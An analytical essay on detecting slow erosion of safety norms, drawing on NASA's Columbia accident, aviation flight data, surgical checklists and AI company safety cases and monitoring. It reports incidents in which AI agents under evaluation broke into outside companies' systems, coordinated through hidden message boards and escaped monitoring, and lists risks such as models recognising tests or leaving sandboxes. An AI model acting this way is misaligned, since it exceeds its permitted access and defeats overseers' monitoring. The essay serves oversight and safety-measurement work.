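| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Ordered a study of the cause but declined to declare an anomaly |
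| January 2003 | The piece that hit Columbia's wing | Managers saw no safety-of-flight issue |

When NASA declared an in-flight anomaly, somebody had to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. After insulating foam broke off a ramp on the space shuttle's external tank in October 2002, a working group recommended declaring one, as NASA had done for every earlier known loss of foam from that ramp. Managers instead gave the tank's engineers until 5 December to report on the cause, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's planned return. During Columbia's flight, the chair of the mission management team looked up the reasoning behind the November launch and called it "lousy" in an email.

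Because managers declined to declare the foam loss an anomaly, it also stayed out of the problem database, which included only foam strikes declared anomalies. Anyone searching the database for a trend would have found fewer strikes than had occurred and would have missed the most recent loss of foam from the ramp.

Before Columbia's last launch, managers knew that foam had broken off the ramp on four earlier flights, all of which landed safely. If each loss had carried a one-in-five chance of destroying the shuttle, all four flights would still have landed safely about 41% of the time. Managers therefore couldn't tell from four safe landings whether the fault was harmless or carried a risk that no airline would accept, and NASA needed tests to find out. It ran no such tests on the wing's leading edge, but the accident investigation board later did.

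### Writing down what has to be true

After Columbia's launch, engineers used a computer model called Crater to predict the damage to its tiles. The foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The engineers also ran it without supervision from the experienced team for the first time, because Boeing had recently moved the work from California to Houston and few veterans were willing to relocate. NASA's shuttle managers had completed a risk assessment three months earlier that predicted this danger, but Boeing had not finished the plan for dealing with it. Somebody looking only for waivers would probably have missed both problems.

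Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a method for such cases in her 2015 paper *A Systems Approach to Risk Management through Leading Safety Indicators*. Any argument that a system is safe depends on assumptions, such as who will operate it and what loads it will bear. Some are wrong from the start, others stop being true as the work changes, and accidents happen when nobody notices. Leveson asks engineers to write down the assumptions, attach a check to each, and decide in advance who must act if a check fails. Each check is a leading indicator, a measurement expected to change before an accident.

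She adds two kinds of preparation. Shaping actions help keep an assumption true, such as training every new analyst on old cases before they work alone. Hedging actions limit the harm if the assumption fails, such as having the old team repeat the calculation. She also marks planned changes, such as an office move, in the calendar as dates to review the assumptions they might break.

For Crater, it would have been enough to record two assumptions: that debris stays within the sizes used to test the model, and that someone experienced checks the result. The first proved false when engineers estimated the size of the foam. They wrote on a slide for their managers that the conditions were "significantly outside" the test data, but they put this at the bottom, under a title suggesting that the model erred on the safe side. Leveson's method would have required a named person to respond to the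 failed check, so the warning's position on the slide would have mattered less.

The method's weak point is its list of assumptions, because people can only write down the ones they know they are making, and a large system has more than anyone could check. Leveson advises against dropping an assumption merely because its failure seems unlikely, since people tend to underestimate the chance of events they would rather not plan for. Her case for the method comes from studying accidents, and it would be stronger if it also compared companies that use the method with companies that don't.

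### Safety cases for training runs

Some industries already write down the argument that their systems are safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A good safety case links each claim to evidence, so a critic can see which link to challenge.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed moving this from deployment to training. The company wrote that it should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability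 adds complexity.

Under the proposal described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several executives, including a head of research, a head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. This gives each case a named owner, which Arvidsson finds missing in most companies. The approver would have research targets but couldn't approve a run alone.

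The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical half of the guidelines. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Many of the recommendations depend on assumptions that someone could check. The table pairs some of these assumptions with possible warning signs.

| Assumption | Sign that it has stopped being true |
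|---|---|
| Monitors can detect bad intentions in a model's written reasoning | They catch fewer planted examples than they did with the previous model |
| The program that grades a model never sees that reasoning | A check of the grader's inputs finds reasoning text |
| The model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere | It recognises more often that it is being tested |
| The isolated test environment holds | A newer model gets out during a trial attack |
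| Investigators can trust the agents' records | Somebody manages to edit a stored transcript |

OpenAI has already reported a change in the first of these, finding that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set level of capability. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without reaching the next level, so the choice of measure is another assumption to watch.

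By November 2026, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use, and from there to the public. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a related system called Control Room. Every research job in which an AI agent acts must be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room checks that a job is still authorised each time the job requests output from a model. If Control Room fails, all such requests are refused.

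This is a big improvement on a spreadsheet because researchers can't forget to log a job, and the company gets a dated list of every job and its safety case without extra work. However, the software can only confirm that somebody approved the safety case, so jobs will still be authorised if reviewers begin to accept weaker arguments.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects something like this to happen. He discusses a stricter scheme, in which outside auditors could halt a company's work until it had answered their concerns. His main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on dangerously with the reviewers' approval.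 He also objects that blocking deployments alone may come too late, and compares it to driving towards a cliff and braking only at the edge. OpenAI's cases for training runs partly address this second objection, but not the first.

NASA's experience supports Westover's first objection, since its waivers also had written justifications, and the 1988 committee found that these were biased towards a conclusion already reached. But even an unconvincing safety case can help detect erosion if the company keeps the old versions. Without knowing how safe the model is, a reviewer can compare this year's case with last year's and look for claims that have disappeared, evidence that has become weaker, and tests that have changed from "required" to "where practical".

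### What companies have recorded about their own lapses

Anthropic published a short list of its own lapses in October 2024, when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its first review of its compliance with the framework found that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to some provisional tests. It also thought that standard techniques might have slightly improved its models' performance in some evaluations. It judged the risk minimal in every case.

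That judgement is probably right for a three-day delay. But Anthropic was assessing itself, and an honest team would also have written "minimal risk" on every line of the invented register. The list is more valuable as a baseline. If a later review found tests running three weeks late, readers could see that delays had grown, which they couldn't if Anthropic had left out the three-day delay as trivial.

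Counting disclosures is a poor way to tell whether a company keeps making the same mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during security tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The same weakness could have caused another breach after the first announcement, which would count against Anthropic's safety practice, or the company could have found the fourth case by searching its older records more thoroughly, which would count in its favour. An incident log can settle this if each entry gives the date of the event, the date of discovery and the cause.

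In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic were both running models without some of their safeguards. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test and that its monitoring failed to flag the agents' activity. The agents had been passing notes to each other for months before the break-in. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring and classifiers that it uses on public versions. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, called missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents but didn't say which ones.

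Testers can have a good reason to switch off safeguards, because they can't find out the worst a model can do if it refuses. This would have been a reasonable exception to record in a register, with the isolated environment and the monitoring as compensating measures and the end of the test as the expiry date. Whoever wrote the entry would also have had to consider what would happen if both measures failed together. OpenAI has since concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models.

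OpenAI was also slow to disclose that its agents had taken over a German website in the spring of 2026 and used it as a message board. Reuters, in the text printed by The Business Times, reported in September that company officials had known for weeks but kept it quiet. A few weeks may be reasonable for an investigation. But telling the public and telling the site's owner are separate duties, so an incident log should record the date of each, and a growing delay in either would be a sign of erosion.

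After the July incident, OpenAI changed how it handles alerts. When monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams involved are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The September guidelines go further and recommend an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Both rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as NASA did before its O-ring problems.

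The 30-minute rule could still erode. Somebody at minute 28 has a strong reason to find that an alert is false if the alternative is pausing an expensive training run. A company can check for this by having another team review a random sample of dismissed alerts without a deadline. If the two teams disagree more often about alerts dismissed in the last few minutes, people are using the false-positive label to avoid a pause. Anybody looking for savings will also be tempted to cut monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds 20% to the computing needed for the model activity being monitored.

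### Exceptions that nobody recognised

The main weakness of an exception register is that people only log what they see as a departure. The NASA engineers Vaughan studied had come to see O-ring damage as acceptable, so they would have filled in a register conscientiously and continued flights despite the damage.

Exceptions can disappear from the record when someone redefines what a rule covers. A critique published by SpaceRef describes how this happened with debris left behind by workers preparing the shuttle. Under new definitions, debris found while work was still going on didn't count as critical, so a count of critical debris would have fallen when the definitions changed. Staff were supposed to clean as they went but did so inconsistently, and inspectors kept finding items left behind. Workers had lost track of 18 tools while preparing Columbia for its last flight.

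A habit can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Regulations required shuttle mission managers to meet every day, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to think daily meetings unnecessary. A log of exceptions would have shown this only if someone had filed an entry for each day without a meeting.

Gaps in coverage are even harder to notice. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had focused especially on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. Nobody needed an exception to monitor evaluations less, because the company had never promised to monitor them more. Leveson's list would have been useful here, because "evaluations are less risky than training" would have been on it as an assumption with an owner.

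A company can look for unrecognised exceptions by checking finished work against its exception register. Every month, someone picks a few finished jobs at random, works out which norms applied to each, and checks what people did. If the checker finds 12 departures in 20 jobs and only three are in the register, the register contains about a quarter of them, so a month with few entries is weak evidence that people followed the norms. Tracking the recorded share over time also shows whether people are getting worse at recognising departures, which a count of register entries can't show.

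Investigators can also start from incidents and close calls, asking which norm should have prevented each one and whether the register contains an exception to that norm. If it does, the approval process failed. If it doesn't, either nobody recognised the departure or the company never had the norm, and these two problems need different fixes.

Barkett and colleagues recommend a pre-mortem, in which people meet before a release, imagine that it has gone badly wrong, and work out a plausible chain of decisions that led there. This helps uncover unlisted assumptions because people who have just agreed that a release is safe have to argue the opposite. They will still miss whatever they all take for granted, so at least one participant should come from outside the team.

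### Judging old decisions fairly

Anyone who studies a register after an accident knows which entry mattered, and that knowledge distorts how they read it, an effect called hindsight bias. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, and told one group no ending. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely than the uninformed group did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

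Experts have the same problem. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anaesthetists judged the quality of care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. The researchers made two versions of each case, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Where they had changed temporary harm to permanent, the share of anaesthetists who called the same care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

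Hindsight bias makes investigators too hard on people who took a reasonable risk and were unlucky. It also makes everybody too lenient about reckless decisions that turned out well, and in a company whose norms are eroding, nearly all decisions have turned out well so far.

Five of the seven known losses from the bipod ramp happened on flights by Columbia, which looked like a pattern that NASA should have caught. The Columbia board debated whether to fault the agency for poor trend analysis. It then found that usable pictures existed for 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but for only 14 of Discovery's 30, so Columbia's bad record was probably due to better photography. Similarly, a team that logs its exceptions thoroughly can look worse in an exception register than teams that log less carefully.

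To guard against hindsight, investigators can rebuild the record in the order in which people received it, as Vaughan did for the Challenger O-rings, and write down what a competent person could have concluded at each date. They can also give outside reviewers a mix of files from before an accident and from uneventful periods, without revealing which is which. If the reviewers find the uneventful files just as alarming, the alarming details don't explain the accident.

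An accident can distort what people do next as well as how they judge the past. A later SpaceRef commentary suggests that NASA may have been wrong to endorse all the board's recommendations at once. It argues that the agency should first have weighed them against its existing list of shuttle risks and programme of upgrades. An AI company whose agent has just escaped may likewise spend so much on containment that it neglects a danger that hasn't yet made the news.

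The best way to protect an exception register is to choose the triggers for outside review before anyone knows how an exception will turn out. A company might decide in January that an exception automatically goes to someone outside the team if it is renewed a third time or if a compensating measure fails a test. If either happens in June, the reviewer doesn't have to argue that this particular exception looks dangerous, which would be difficult while everything is going well.

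## Detecting slow change in records of work

Some records are created automatically, so unlike an exception register, they don't depend on anyone noticing a departure from a norm. When an engineer approves a code change, software stores the time, whether or not the engineer read every line. AI companies accumulate these timestamps through ordinary work, and a slow change in them can reveal a loosening norm that nobody would have thought to log.

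### What to measure

An AI company could calculate the five measurements below from records it probably already keeps.

| Measurement | What erosion could look like | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Days between the final version of a model and its release | The interval shrinks from release to release | Tests on earlier versions; faster tests that find just as much |
| Share of planned tests finished before release | Falls below 100% and stays there | A plan that has become shorter |
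| Share of monitoring alerts closed without a written review | Rises, especially near launches | Reviews copied from the last alert; alerts that a new setting no longer raises |
| Review time per code change | Large changes get approval within minutes | A reviewer who opens the change and goes to lunch |
| Share of internal use that monitors cover | Falls as use grows | Use that nobody counted; monitors that run but catch little |

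The share of planned tests that a company completes can mislead, because the plan itself may shrink. A company that plans ten tests and finishes ten scores 100%, and so does one that cuts its plan from ten to six and finishes six. Counting finished tests against the original list of ten avoids this problem, as long as someone keeps that list.

Averages over all code changes are misleading because thousands of trivial changes hide the few large ones. It is better to track review time per line for the largest tenth of changes. This figure can fall even when every reviewer works as hard as before. For example, if AI agents double the amount of code and the company hires no more reviewers, each line gets half the review time.

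Two measurements together often explain more than either alone. If a company spends fewer days testing before release but still finishes all ten original tests, it has probably made the tests faster. If it also finishes fewer of the original tests, it has probably dropped some. People can game any of these figures once managers turn them into targets, so the figures are best used as a reason to investigate.

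### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The two companies' published figures mostly concern monitoring. In 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of agent activity fell outside its monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. That figure described the coding agents that staff use inside the company, not evaluations like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Coverage by this measure could therefore have stayed above 99.9% throughout the break-in.

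OpenAI also reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, and more. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents* questioned this comparison. The doubt is reasonable because employees report only what they notice, so the comparison can't show what both they and the monitor missed.

Anthropic's coverage is much lower. Roughly half of the text that its models process as agents goes to a monitor that reads both the request and the answer, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A second stage filters out false positives, and researchers read the about 50 agent transcripts a week that it passes on. Anthropic acknowledges that the system doesn't cover all agent use and that there are simple ways to disable it.

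OpenAI and Anthropic counted different things, so these figures don't show that OpenAI monitors better. Each figure is more useful when compared with the same company's next report. Even then, the 50 transcripts should be reported with the total number of transcripts. If agent use doubles in a year and researchers still read 50 transcripts a week, the share they read halves but the reported number stays the same.

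Sometimes the records are incomplete. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that screen exchanges with a model, to block help with dangerous weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms through which outside workers give feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. A chart of flagged exchanges on those platforms would have shown zero every week, whether or not anyone had asked for anything dangerous.

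A company can catch this kind of gap by comparing two independent counts. The servers that run a model can count the exchanges they handle, and the classifiers can count the ones they screen. The totals should match, apart from approved exemptions, and a difference of 133 million would have been hard to overlook.

Alert records have a different weakness, which is that staff may not act on them early enough. On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, another team had seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI has since concluded that some early signals "could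 have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

If the measure were the number of neglected alerts, the June alert would probably have counted as a success, because people investigated it and made a decision. That number doesn't measure whether the decision was right. It would help to add a field to each alert for related observations the responder has checked. An empty field on 27 June would at least have shown that nobody had connected the alert with what the other team saw in May.

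Outsiders can also calculate some intervals from published dates. Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence for a pilot report on sabotage risk on 20 August 2025 and finalised the report on 26 October, 67 days later. Its release decisions did not depend on this report, so the interval doesn't measure testing before release. But if later reports of the same kind took 40 days and then 20, readers could ask which parts of the review had become shorter. The data needed to study code review probably exist too, since Anthropic lists the monitoring of proposed code changes among the safeguards in its February 2026 risk report.

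### Fixed and moving baselines

In the earlier worked example, the accepted testing time fell after each hurried release. Whether an alarm detects this decline depends on its baseline. The table compares an alarm set 25% below the currently accepted time with one set 25% below the original 20 days.

| Release | Days spent | Accepted time | Moving alarm sounds below | Fixed alarm sounds below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
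| 1st | 16.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 2nd | 14.7 | 18.4 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| 3rd | 13.5 | 16.9 | 12.7 | 15.0 |

The fixed alarm sounds at the second release. The moving alarm never sounds, because each release falls only 20% short of the accepted time.

A dashboard that compares each quarter only with the one before can't detect slow erosion, so a company also needs at least one fixed baseline. Moving baselines are still useful for other purposes. If an engineer wants to know whether a monitor broke last night, yesterday is a better comparison than last year.

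Sometimes a company has to change even that baseline. If automated tests now do in five days what people did in 20, an alarm set at 15 days is useless. The company should then record the date of the change and the evidence that the new tests find as much as the old ones did, and start a second baseline while keeping the first on the chart. Otherwise, a manager who dislikes an alarm can remove it by changing the baseline.

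Public promises make good baselines because they have a date. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI said staff would receive an alert within 30 minutes if problems arose, according to CyberScoop. The company could plot the actual delay each week against the 30-minute limit.

### The cumulative sum chart

An alarm set at 25% below the baseline has no memory. A measurement could stay 10% below the baseline for a year without setting it off. The cumulative sum chart, a method from industrial quality control, adds up small shortfalls until they are too large to be chance:

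C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is how far observation t lies from the baseline in the worrying direction, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how much the observations normally scatter. Subtracting the allowance k from every observation keeps ordinary scatter from accumulating. The total C can't fall below zero, so a run of good weeks can't offset later bad ones. The method raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit, h.

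*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that the best value of k is half the size of the shift the company wants to catch, so the common default of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. A smaller k picks up smaller shifts but reacts more slowly to large ones.

Suppose staff normally write a review for 90% of monitoring alerts, with a standard deviation of four percentage points from week to week. The share then starts to fall by 0.4 points a week, or 0.1 standard deviations. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, and leaving out the random scatter, the chart develops like this:

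| Week | Alerts with a written review | z | z − k | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.0% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 87.6% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 86.4% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 85.2% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 84.4% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 84.0% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The alarm sounds in week 15, when the share is still 84%. A simpler chart that signals only when a single value is three standard deviations from the baseline would not signal until week 30, when the share has fallen to 78%.

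Noise in real data narrows the gap between the two methods. One unusually bad week on top of the drift can cross the three-standard-deviation limit early, and if the scatter is normally distributed, the simpler chart has a slightly better than even chance of signaling by week 19. The cumulative sum will usually still signal first, but by less than 15 weeks.

False alarms are rare with these settings. SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999) gives an average of 931 observations between false alarms for a chart that detects shifts in one direction, and 465 for one that detects shifts in both. If the measurement suddenly shifts by one standard deviation, the one-directional chart detects this after about ten observations on average. A chart with a single limit at three standard deviations would take about 44 and give slightly more false alarms.

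With weekly data, 931 observations take almost 18 years. However, a company that runs 20 such charts should expect a false alarm about once a year. It will get more if neighbouring weeks resemble each other, as they do around a launch, because the calculation assumes that weeks are independent. The company can test the charts on old records first and raise h if the alarms come too often. Free software such as Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024) can also calculate the expected delay for a gradual drift.

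A moving baseline would also prevent this chart from detecting the decline. If the company recalculated its baseline every week from the previous eight weeks, the falling share would never be more than 0.45 standard deviations below it. That is less than k, so C would stay at zero however far the share fell.

The method also needs frequent data. Fifteen observations take 15 weeks if the company measures something weekly, such as alerts, code reviews or monitoring coverage. With one observation per release and ten releases a year, they take 18 months, and by then the company may have replaced its whole approach to testing. For per-release data, the company is better off comparing each release with the original baseline and having somebody look at the plot.

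When an alarm sounds, the last time C left zero roughly marks when the change began. In the example this was week 6, which is a little late but close enough to ask what else happened that month. Perhaps a launch took two reviewers away, or a new tool began to produce more alerts. The chart can't show which of these happened, or whether the change was erosion or an improvement that made some reviews unnecessary.

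### Flight data monitoring

Airlines have the most mature version of this kind of measurement, called flight data monitoring, in which they routinely analyse recordings from ordinary flights. Airbus' *Flight Data Analysis (FDA), a Predictive Tool for Safety Management System (SMS)* describes how software compares each flight with preset values to detect when the crew flew outside standard procedures. When the software finds a deviation, the airline uses statistics to check whether it was isolated or part of a trend. *CAP 739* (2013), the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on the practice, includes a section on providing a baseline for measuring change.

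Flight recordings can reveal deviations from procedure that crews have come to see as normal. In 2015, safety leaders at United Airlines were worried that pilots tolerated unstabilised approaches, in which, for example, an aircraft nears the runway at the wrong speed or height. An instructor at the airline called the problem invisible and insidious, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Normalization of Deviance* (2015). Crews whose landings all end well get no warning from experience, but the recorder still stores their speed and height on each approach.

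Pilots have reason to dislike being recorded, and many programmes promise not to use the data to punish them. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) reported that such non-punitive monitoring would become an international standard for some commercial operators from January 2005.

A 2014 crash led to an unusually large study of one skipped procedure. On 31 May, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, after its pilots abandoned the takeoff, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the flight controls in place. They would have discovered this if they had moved the controls through their full range before takeoff, as the manufacturer requires. Investigators found that the crew had not completed this check before 98% of the aircraft's previous 175 takeoffs.

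The investigators asked the National Business Aviation Association to find out how common this was. The association's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) used anonymous data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. A check counted as complete only if each required control surface moved fully in both directions, with an allowance for sensor error.

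| Check before takeoff | Flights | Share of all flights |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | 22,458 | 15.62% |
| None | 2,923 | 2.03% |
| Total incomplete | 25,381 | 17.66% |

After the accident, the share of flights with no check at all fell from 2.80% to 1.47%. The share with a partial check was much larger and hardly changed. Overall, crews failed to complete the check on 17.66% of flights before the final accident report and on 17.58% in the three months after it. News of the accident may have persuaded some crews not to skip the whole check, but others still did only part of it.

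A cumulative sum chart with early 2013 as its baseline would have been of little use here, because the rate was already high when the data began. Either the norm had eroded before anyone measured it, or crews had never fully adopted it. A company therefore needs to compare its practice with the written rule as well as with its own past, since a steady rate may only mean that the erosion has already happened.

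The study probably understates the problem, because only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a monitoring programme, and those operators are likely to be more careful than the rest. But manufacturers describe the check in different ways, so some crews may have thought they had completed it. According to Flying, anonymity made operators willing to share their data but also kept researchers from asking crews why they skipped the check. A crew like the one at Bedford, which almost never did the full check, would not show up in an average of 17.66%. An AI company could examine its own records team by team, though it would need a promise like the airlines' to get honest answers about what it found.

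### When the record doesn't match the work

A flight recorder measures what the controls did, but many other safety records are checklists that people fill in. Hospitals have found that completed checklists can differ greatly from what happened.

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through it before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the medical records of 45 gynaecological operations with video and sound recordings of the same operations. All took place in one room at a Copenhagen hospital between August and October 2021. The hospital's version had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. The researchers counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the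 right stage.

| Checklist item | Ticked in the record | Observed on video |
|---|---|---|
| All items, on average | 89% | 47% |
| Patient's identity confirmed before anaesthesia | 87% | 100% |
| Procedure confirmed before the first cut | 100% | 100% |
| Anaesthetic team's expected problems discussed | 89% | 22% |
| Team members introduced | 96% | 7% |
| Patient's position confirmed before the first cut | 96% | 0% |

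Part of the gap comes from the strict definition. Staff counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the final stage. They also checked the anaesthesia machine and the patient's oxygen sensor without announcing it. The 47% therefore understates the teams' safety work. But introductions have to be spoken, so the records were also wrong about some items that matter for teamwork.

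The records looked much more accurate when the question was only whether each stage took place. Both the records and the videos showed that the teams had carried out the first two stages in every operation. The records showed the last stage in 93% of operations, and the videos showed it in 80%. A hospital that asked only this question would have concluded that its records were fairly accurate, and would have missed most of the difference between the records and the videos.

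The median record had 98% of its items ticked, but teams completed at most 72% of the items in any operation on video. Real work varies from day to day, so records that are nearly always perfect are a reason to check them against the work itself. The records also left out some work that was done. Teams confirmed every patient's identity before anaesthesia, but the nurse sometimes left that box empty.

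This small study covered one room, so it can't show how large the gap is in other hospitals. The staff had agreed to the cameras, which may have made them more careful, although the system had already been running in the department for nearly a year. Hospitals in Colorado likewise reported that the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey found inconsistent use. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) therefore relied on trained observers, who submitted 854 observations from ten hospitals.

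Unreliable records can also hide whether a norm works. A study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, which Møller and colleagues discuss, found no reduction in deaths or complications after the province made the checklist compulsory, although the hospitals reported using it in 98% of cases. Critics objected that these were self-reports, that staff had received no formal training and that the study covered only three months before and after the change. The reported 98% doesn't show whether the checklist was ineffective or many teams ticked it without really using it.

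An AI company could compare its records with the work more easily than a hospital can, because computers already log most of a model evaluation. Whoever does the monthly spot checks of finished work could look up how many questions the model answered in a test marked "complete", which version of the model took it, and whether the test ran before the release decision. The Copenhagen study suggests defining "complete" beforehand. Otherwise, a team that ran 200 of 1,000 planned questions can mark the test complete in good faith, and the next team can do the same after 150.

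## Asking staff through surveys and interviews

Computer records can show that an engineer approved a large code change in four minutes, but somebody has to ask the engineer to learn whether they were in a hurry, trusted the colleague who wrote it, or had stopped expecting reviews to find anything. Factories and power plants have used questionnaires to ask staff this kind of question since about 1980, and researchers have compared the answers with accident records often enough to know roughly how informative they are.

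### How a safety climate questionnaire works

In 1980, the psychologist Dov Zohar tested a 40-item questionnaire in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Workers rated how much safety counted in their company, including their managers' attitude to it. Companies with better scores also had safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. According to a review by Griffin and Curcuruto, Zohar defined safety climate as a unified set of beliefs that workers hold. One engineer's concern may therefore be correct without reflecting the company's safety climate.

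Later questionnaires focus on situations where safety conflicts with other goals. Staff learn a company's real priorities from choices such as whether a manager delays a shipment for safety, since praising safety in a speech requires no sacrifice. Typical items cover whether managers are strict about safety even when work is behind schedule and whether the supervisor insists on protective equipment that is uncomfortable to wear. Staff answer on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

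A questionnaire needs separate items about executives and launch leads, because a question about "management" would not distinguish between them. An AI company could have executives who mean what they wrote in the safety framework and a launch lead who treats it as a formality. Zohar and Luria (2005) argued that researchers had studied the climate of whole organisations and of their subunits only separately, and set out to study how the two are related.

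A company can also use an existing questionnaire, such as the Nordic one that Kines (2011) describes, which has 50 items in seven groups. But Kines warns that few such questionnaires have kept the same structure across different settings, so an AI company would have to test one on its own staff first.

### Checking agreement before averaging

Researchers usually average the answers of a team or site, but first they check that there is a shared view to average. They compare the variance of the answers, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, with the variance that random answers would have:

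r = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random answers)

If people chose each of the five numbers equally often, the variance would be 2. An r of 1 means complete agreement, and an r near 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often look for an r of at least 0.7. The table shows three invented teams of eight people.

| Answers | Mean | Variance | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
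| 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3.5 | 2.25 | −0.125 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody in the second team holds the moderate view suggested by its mean of 3.5. Half of them think their manager would delay a launch to finish a safety test, and half think the manager wouldn't. The team has no shared norm, and the company should find out why. The two halves may report to different people, or one half may have joined after the last big launch.

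The formula also overstates agreement, because it assumes that people who aren't thinking hard choose all five numbers equally often, which they rarely do. If they choose 3 a fifth of the time and 4 and 5 two-fifths of the time each, random answers have a variance of only 0.56. The first team's r then drops from 0.75 to 0.11, so much of its apparent agreement could just be politeness.

Small teams cause another problem. People within a team or site disagree a lot, so an average of a few answers depends heavily on who happened to reply. If p is the share of all variation in the answers that comes from differences between groups, and n is the number of people who answer in each group, then the reliability of a group's average is:

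reliability = n × p / (1 + (n − 1) × p)

When p is 5%, the average score from 46 people has a reliability of 0.71, just above the usual minimum of 0.7, and the average from eight people has a reliability of 0.30. Most teams in an AI company are closer to eight people than to 46, so a ranking of teams by climate score would be mostly noise unless the teams differed a great deal.

### Whether the answers predict accidents

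*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus and colleagues, 2010) points out that many studies have compared safety climate scores with injuries that happened before the survey. This is a weak test of whether the scores predict injuries, because people who have just seen a colleague get hurt may give their company a worse score. Better studies survey staff first and count accidents afterwards.

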